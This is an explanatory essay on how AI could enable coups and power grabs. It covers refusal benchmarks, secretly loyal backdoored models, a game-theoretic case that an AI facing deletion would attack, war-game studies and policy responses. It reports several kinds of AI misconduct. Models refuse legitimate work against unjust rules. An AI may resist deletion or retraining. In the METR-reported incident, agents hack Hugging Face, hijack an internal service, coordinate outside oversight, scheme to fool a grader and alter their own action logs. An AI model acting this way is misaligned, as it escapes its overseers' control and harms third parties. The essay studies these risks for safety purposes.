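| Safeguard | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| AI refuses to break the law | Open help with a coup or with illegal hacking |
| Several officers control separate groups of military AI, or must approve orders together | One leader commanding enough machines to seize power |
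| The army uses AI from several independent developers | One developer's secret loyalty spreading through the whole army |
| AI refuses to plant secret loyalties, and developers log and review its use | An executive using AI researchers to corrupt the next model |
| Defenders use the best hacking AI first, to secure critical systems | A plotter hacking into the army's robots |
| Several public bodies oversee AI weapons research | A company or an official secretly building a private army |
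| Legislators, auditors and many employees also get AI that is good at strategy | One person having far better advice than everyone else |
| Officials may not use government AI for party purposes | A ruling party using the state to stay in power |

Developers would enforce these rules with audits, security that even the chief executive cannot bypass, and mock takeover attempts by their own staff. They could also take a digital fingerprint of each model after training and store copies in several places, so that any later change to the model would be detectable.

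A leader determined to seize power would try to abolish such safeguards. Forethought replies that some can't be removed without other people's consent, and that many leaders would take power only if they had an easy chance. The first point is plausible for contracts and for rules that divide control of the army, but much less so for a company's internal policies, which its chief executive can rewrite.

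An AI required to obey the law might refuse to help with a coup, but once the plotters had won and written new laws, it might also refuse to help anyone resist them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that language models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority.

### Would models refuse to help?

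In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past dictatorships. When asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every request. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

All five models complied almost every time when Hall hid the request in ordinary programming work. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database that scored citizens on their behaviour. Claude helped maintain a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. The surrounding code made the purpose plain, but the models mentioned it only occasionally. Someone plotting a coup could divide most of the work into tasks like these.

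In September, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapted the test for ten models and three languages, and included military coups among its eight subjects. It argues that authoritarian control of information carries over into what models refuse. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports later results from Hall's test, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

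Models also refuse more often when more people stand to lose power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power without reducing anyone else's, and 23.6% of those in which the user took it from others. When the user took power from others, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% if the loser was an individual to 41.3% if it was a whole society. The odds of a refusal roughly doubled if the user claimed to be an AI agent. This might slow a coup in which AI systems give each other orders, unless they pretended to be people.

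It is hard to say how high these refusal rates should be. The requests in PowerBench did not mention illegal means, and a model that refused every such request would also turn away the many people who seek power legitimately, such as members of an opposition party.

Tests of public models reveal little about what the people Forethought worries about most could do with AI. Some employees at AI companies can already use versions without the usual restrictions, and an executive could order one that never refuses. Hall acknowledges that his test cannot measure this kind of power. Training models to refuse protects better against ordinary users and minor officials than against whoever controls the training.

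### Could anyone find a secret loyalty?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find secret loyalties planted in AI models. They trained small and medium-sized versions of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to serve a particular politician. The models behaved normally with most people. But when acting on a user's extreme views would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of the relevant test conversations, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

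Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by talking to the models. They asked about it directly, started the models' answers for them and had them write both sides of a conversation. When they did not name the politician, none of these methods ever worked, even when the questions referred to the behaviour that triggered the loyalty. When they did, the most successful method exposed it in 17% of attempts on one of the main models. They also used Petri, an automated auditor, but it could not reliably tell these models from normal ones with or without the name.

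Reading the training data worked better. Another AI model rated random samples of 100 conversations for how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When only about 3% was planted, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

These results are encouraging about outsiders and junior employees, who could tamper with the data but not stop others from reading it, but less so about a chief executive, who might control both the data and the people who check it. In that case, auditors would need a legal right to see everything, as Forethought recommends. A real attacker could also disguise the data better. But Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that look inside a model, and auditors worried about a coup would have a fairly short list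 of people to test for.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also think that defenders have an advantage when they can look for a specific beneficiary. They mention a leading model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. In July 2025 users found Grok 4 consulting Musk's posts in this way. Grok displayed its searches, so the behaviour was not well hidden, and it may have been accidental. But it shows that a model can favour its owner without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

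Defenders can also monitor a model while people use it, but an attacker might corrupt the monitor too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 planted examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into an AI filter. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Dave Banerjee (2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages overall but still have work to do.

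It is also unclear who would check models for loyalty to a president. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the US government has every reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer. But the executive branch has no such reason to look for models that favour itself, so Congress or the courts would have to appoint their own auditors.

### Amodei's ranking

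In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei ranked those most likely to misuse AI to seize power. He considered how much AI each has, how much political power it starts with and whether it has a history of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies, which he found "somewhat awkward" to include.

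Amodei's ranking combines two dangers. China's rulers already face no elections or independent courts, so AI could make their power permanent and help them extend it abroad. A democracy could lose the checks it has on its leaders. If American developers win the race, as Amodei wants, Chinese domination becomes less likely, and the second and fourth groups on his list become the main concern.

Amodei ranked companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious. He did warn that they could use their products to brainwash millions of users. If he is right, a company is unlikely to be able to raise its own army, but a secret loyalty would let it use the state's. Forethought therefore worries more about company leaders than he does. Amodei also has an interest in this ranking, which puts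 his own industry at the bottom and supports his case for denying chips to China.

He wanted democracies to rule out AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He considered autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies might need them for defence. He mainly feared that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also suggested that companies promise not to stockpile weapons or let one person use large amounts of compute without accountability. In February, according to Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident".

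### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Later that month, the US government demanded that Amodei give up limits of this kind. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

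Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, three days after the war with Iran began, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

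Anthropic argued in its public statement that AI can combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life. It also said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that it had offered to help improve them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hall quotes Hegseth accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

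Both sides reasonably feared unchecked power. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an army cannot depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of a war. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law does not yet cover what the technology can do. Amodei had pointed out in January that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI would make the recordings useful. The demand for "any lawful use" is not evidence that anyone was planning a coup.

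Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The judge considered it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

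The law in the second case concerns the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. They rejected the retaliation claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for regulation.

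On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The ruling was still in force in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

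The dispute tested one of Forethought's safeguards. Forethought had hoped that contracts would restrain governments, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic kept its terms, but the Pentagon dropped the company. Forethought also wants military AI that sometimes refuses orders, and Claude's refusals helped convince the court that it was a risk. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, other developers have a strong reason to sell the Pentagon AI that always obeys. A rule that binds every supplier would probably have to come from Congress.

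### Rivals, institutions and trust

Competition between developers makes it harder for any one group to gain exclusive access. The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best public ones, so a plotter's opponents would have good AI too. They might use it to find weaknesses in the plotter's systems or notice a propaganda campaign. But a lag of a few months would matter more if AI sped up research, and opponents with few chips could run far fewer copies of their models than the plotter could.

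Competition between companies offers less protection against a head of state, who can regulate all of them or take them over. Amodei similarly argues that several countries with equally good AI might keep each other from conquest while each used AI to repress its own people.

Institutions can also resist. In the Anthropic case, one court ruled against the government, and a judge on the other court dissented. The company's supporters included 149 former judges, a former defence secretary and employees of OpenAI and Google. But the 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled. South Korea's lawmakers acted within hours, but they depended on soldiers being reluctant to stop them.

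A plotter would also have to trust the AI. If auditors cannot tell whether a model is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the chief executive cannot rule out that it is loyal to someone else or to no one. Testing the model with a full rehearsal might give the plot away. Human accomplices would have reason to hesitate, because the new ruler could replace them with machines as soon as they had helped.

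These doubts would discourage a careful leader from a sudden coup more than from the gradual path, where the leader can test each step and deny it if it fails. They would not stop a reckless leader, or one who misjudged the AI. Forethought warns that a coup could succeed with AI that was only pretending to be loyal and might later take power for itself.

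## AI systems as parties to a conflict

An AI system that only pretended to serve a plotter would itself be competing for power. Goldstein argues in the 2025 paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that, to be a party to a conflict with people, such a system would need goals that conflict with theirs, the ability to plan around what others will do, and roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems could not fight effectively, and vastly stronger ones would have virtually no reason to negotiate with people.

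AI systems could become parties to a conflict without having a country of their own. Goldstein suggests that they might begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money online and eventually pay for their own protection. They could also fight a civil war, as most human combatants now do. Copies of one model would find it easiest to start organizing, because they might share goals and act almost as a single party.

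### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026) begin *AI Rights for Human Safety* with the fact that the law treats AI as property. Suppose a company owns a model whose goals overlap 40% with the company's. A replacement with an 80% overlap would be worth more, so the company will want to delete or retrain the model. A model that can plan has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve its goals afterwards. Police and courts would side with the company, so the model would have to treat them as opponents too.

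Salib and Goldstein model conflict between people and a misaligned AI system as a game in which each side can attack or hold back. In their model, attacks by people include shutting the system down and retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI system each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Threatening to punish the AI system would not help, because it already expects deletion. The commitment problem arises here too, because no court could enforce a contract not to fight after one side had destroyed the other.

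The result depends on Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, which are illustrative, and they acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game. Suppose that people hold back and that an AI attack is worth 5,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The system should then attack only if its chance of success is above 60%, which is far beyond any current model's. But a system that expects to be deleted gains nothing by holding back, so even a small chance of success makes attacking worthwhile. The danger therefore depends less on how strong the system is than on what it expects people to do, at least if it cares about what happens after its deletion.

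Goldstein's paper adds a second cause of war, disagreement about who would win. If war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% from fighting, and both would do better by splitting everything equally. But if each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 56%, and no division can give both that much. Such mistakes are likely because people cannot measure AI abilities well and those abilities sometimes increase suddenly.

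Such a war would also be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare cities or prisoners because both sides have them. An AI system may have neither, so it may have nothing similar to offer in return. Goldstein proposes better measurement, a cap on increases in AI ability, and possibly citizenship or territory for AI systems.

### Legal rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Their aim is to give AI systems something to lose, and they do not base the proposal on whether AI can suffer.

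They first consider a right not to be deleted, and find it too fragile. In their example, this right gives an obedient system 1,500 instead of nothing and leaves people with 3,500 instead of 5,000. The system now prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people still prefer exploiting the system to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if exploiting a system without rights were worth only 3,999 to people, the arrangement would fail, because the system would need more than 1,000 and people would need more than 3,000, which together exceed 3,999.

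Trade creates new value instead of dividing what exists. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

If future gains count for less than present ones, attacking can be the better choice however long trade lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave this discounting out, and suggest that including it would only raise the number of exchanges needed for trade to be better. If each exchange counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is above 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, both sides would have to value next year's trade at more than about 80% of this year's. With one a week, the figure is 97%. A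 risk that trade will stop has the same effect. If that risk is 0.1% at each exchange, the expected value of trade is only 3,000.

Each side would also have to trust the other. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 and the other side will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 6,000*q*, while attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so cooperation is better only if *q* is above one half. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides might still attack, so they want governments to grant AIs rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a sign of good faith that requires giving something up.

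Trade also requires people to have something to sell. An AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself, because its chips would be more useful elsewhere. But energy, unlike AI chips, is something people need to live, so a system short of energy might do better to seize the power supply than to pay workers who use some of it. This exception matters because electricity is already the main physical obstacle to building data centres in America.

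One objection is that property would make a hostile AI system stronger. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves, and would let regulators inspect them. They also argue that rights can hardly make war more likely, because a moderately powerful misaligned system without rights would attack anyway. This argument depends on the payoffs they assume. If the system would have held back, or if people could have controlled it, rights would give it money and time without preventing an attack. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which presents rights as an alternative to tight control of AI, acknowledges that granting rights to systems that show signs of misalignment appears risky.

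Giving AI systems rights could prevent a war but still leave them in charge. If they owned 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of the total after about 30 years without any attack or broken contract.

### What a race adds

Salib and Goldstein treat people as a single player, but a race has at least two groups of people, each worried about the other. A misaligned AI system could exploit this in several ways.

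Developers and armies that fear falling behind will rely on AI for more of their work and supervise it less. An AI system in conflict with them would then not have to break into much, because they would already have given it access. Competition would also make it harder to introduce legal rights for AI, because a company that gave its models a share of their earnings or computing time would keep less for itself than a rival that did not.

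Rivals would also find it hard to respond together. If the United States found that its best model was dangerous, switching it off could mean giving up its lead, and Beijing might suspect a trick if Washington asked it to do the same. An escaped system could exploit this by offering one government better weapons in return for protection. Cortés similarly found local allies against the Aztecs. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND analysis whose author argues that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide, which no government could do alone.

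AI systems on opposing sides might bargain with each other, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. If both would rather share power than risk destruction, they could agree to hold their own governments back. They would also have a commitment problem, because either could cheat. Unlike a human negotiator, an AI system could in principle let its opponent inspect it, but nobody can yet reliably read a large model's intentions from its weights. The deal would also be hard to keep secret if people monitored their messages.

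### Language models in simulated crises

In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a study of how language models behave when they act as governments. In each simulation, eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model, interacted over 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose among 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

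All five models tended to escalate unpredictably and often built up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and cautious. It justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it!" These models are now long out of date, and no government would have chosen the unfinished GPT-4 as an adviser.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other or themselves, each as the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

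In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models had eight ways to make concessions or surrender and never chose one. When one side used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 18% of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained and usually lost when a game had no fixed end, but it escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

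The 95% figure does not predict what a government with an AI adviser would do. Nobody dies in a war game, and a player that loses territory loses only the game. Models have also learned from many books about nuclear strategy and war, so they may be writing the kind of story the setting suggests. Human players can be reckless in war games too. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices.

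The games are better evidence that calm behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. An official who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it timid. Real crises usually have deadlines, and a government that is losing a race may feel that it is always under one.

These models were also playing for the countries they were assigned. None of them tried to gain power for itself, and two copies of the same model on opposite sides still acted as enemies. This is weak evidence against the fear that AI systems would naturally side with each other, because the researchers had told them to compete and given them no reason to do otherwise.

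### The attack on Hugging Face

Outside war games, AI agents have already worked together against people's wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice target using one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be beaten that way. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

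METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

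Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and believed that an automated grader would reject a code they had not obtained in the intended way. They spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have passed by handing in the code.

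One agent organised much of this work and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could help only the other agents. An agent that still had most of its budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

On 10 and 11 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. They accessed private databases and code. Early on 12 July most of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

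The agents knew that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few still ruled out some actions. When one agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did. About 7% of the agents altered the records of their own actions as small tests of a method they hoped would fool the grader.

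OpenAI had an earlier warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused one of its internal services to fail. Agents turned out to have taken control of the service and to be using it to exchange messages. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the service and approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message board running. The quick restart looks like the kind of haste that a race encourages, but METR did not examine why OpenAI restarted so soon.

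METR's account has limits. There was far too much material for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and METR could not rule out that these copies had misled it about what other copies had done. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although METR says the account notes any omission important to its conclusions. The period ended on 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents broke into more of its systems after that.

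### A test gone wrong or a bid for power

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were trying to pass their test. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents were stealing solutions. METR concluded that learning about the grader mattered more, but both motives come from the task. The main organiser apparently lost interest in Hugging Face once it seemed unrelated to the test. The agents rarely tried to hide from people, and those that lost their access mostly waited or told the others. OpenAI had also trained them to cooperate in some settings, so they may have taken messages from other agents as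 instructions.

The agents' methods suggest a more alarming reading. Of the same 100 agents, 66 were interested in gaining passwords or shared computer systems, and 21 in helping the group. They divided up the work, followed leaders, built tools for general use and took over computers belonging to several organisations. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

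The two readings are compatible, because access and allies are useful for almost any goal. Goldstein makes this point about AI in general, and these agents sought both in order to pass an exam. The incident therefore suggests that a system can start to gather power without wanting it for its own sake, and that hundreds of copies may join in if the first few do. It is poor evidence that AI systems want to rule anyone.

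We would learn more from seeing what such agents do when their task is over, or when people try to stop them and they can resist. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances. Its account does not show them fighting to avoid deletion, which drives the conflict in Salib and Goldstein's model. Some gave up their own chances for the sake of the others. But a group whose members will make that sacrifice is also harder to deter, because it loses very little when one agent is shut down.

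It would also be hard to make a contract with such a group. Salib and Goldstein leave open how the law should count AI systems. The attackers were about 700 agents running on two models, in a group that no person had set up, and most of them were gone within a week. A court would first have to decide whether the party to the contract was each agent, each model or the whole group.

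## Attempts to slow the race, September to December 2026

The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Dario Amodei that AI companies had to slow down. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately keeping frontier AI research below its maximum speed without stopping it. His other reason was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable than OpenAI's but behaved as badly could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

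Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Models can now deceive, cheat and hack, so there is something to study. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. His plan had three steps:

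1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as METR, roughly the access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how models are trained. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
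3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step fills a gap in Anthropic's May paper on 2028, which had not asked American companies to slow down together.

### Support from rivals, objections from governments

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that AI development is "walking a narrow middle path". Their support mattered because each company's best excuse for hurrying is that the others won't wait. It also required no sacrifice from them, since nobody had yet set a limit for them to obey.

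Within two days, President Trump had rejected the call for a slowdown. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*), and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and thinks it is unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident.

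Trump's last remark is worrying for anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup. A strong president might well restrain AI companies, but without any other guardrail, the president would be unrestrained.

China objected to a different part of the essay, in which Amodei urged the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them abroad. China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

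Xiang has a point, because China would be agreeing to slow down while behind, with fewer chips than it could otherwise buy and only America's word that the lead would never be used against it. But Amodei's demand also makes sense, because if American companies slowed down while China bought all the chips it wanted, China could overtake them. Parrack's argument that the United States has room for pacing likewise depends on the country's roughly nine-to-one advantage in compute. The chip controls that make a slowdown acceptable to Washington therefore also make Beijing suspect a trap. Relaxing some of the controls in return for inspections might satisfy both governments, though Amodei wants to maintain them.

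### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi Jinping visited Washington two weeks after the essay appeared. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the visit produced no major breakthroughs.

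The two governments used different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, published a day later, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to the new name. American officials therefore use "SI" even for an ordinary chatbot, while most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far better than people.

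The United States and China could use different names if they agreed on what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for a warning. By 17 November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

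People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A closer precedent is the superpowers' 1971 promise to notify each other of certain events, including any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and any unidentified object detected by their missile-warning systems. An officer could tell whether one of those events had happened, but it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified under the 2026 agreement. The attack did no obvious harm to China, but Chinese safety researchers would want to hear about such an event.

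If runaway agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, a warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an act of war. But Beijing might not believe the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

The Trump administration sought to limit what the talks could become. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

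On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. They agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation while Xi asked for joint work on safety.

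The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said on television the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the promise in two ways. People must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, or a person must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Even the weaker second version goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a person would still count as "involved" if they approved a recommendation without time to examine it.

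None of this obliges either country to build AI more slowly, and Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new chip restrictions to test the relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

With no law in prospect, Anthropic took some steps alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights,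 and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead of which six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that a series of AI models, each building the next, cannot advance faster than people can follow.

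The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and pretraining can use the results when it starts in January.

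Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made their own estimates for the waiting periods:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

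*Lifland's figures are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself because every new generation of models has to go through it. The delay does not grow much further because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, and the longer estimate assumes that it covers every small improvement. The two sets of results are similar, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

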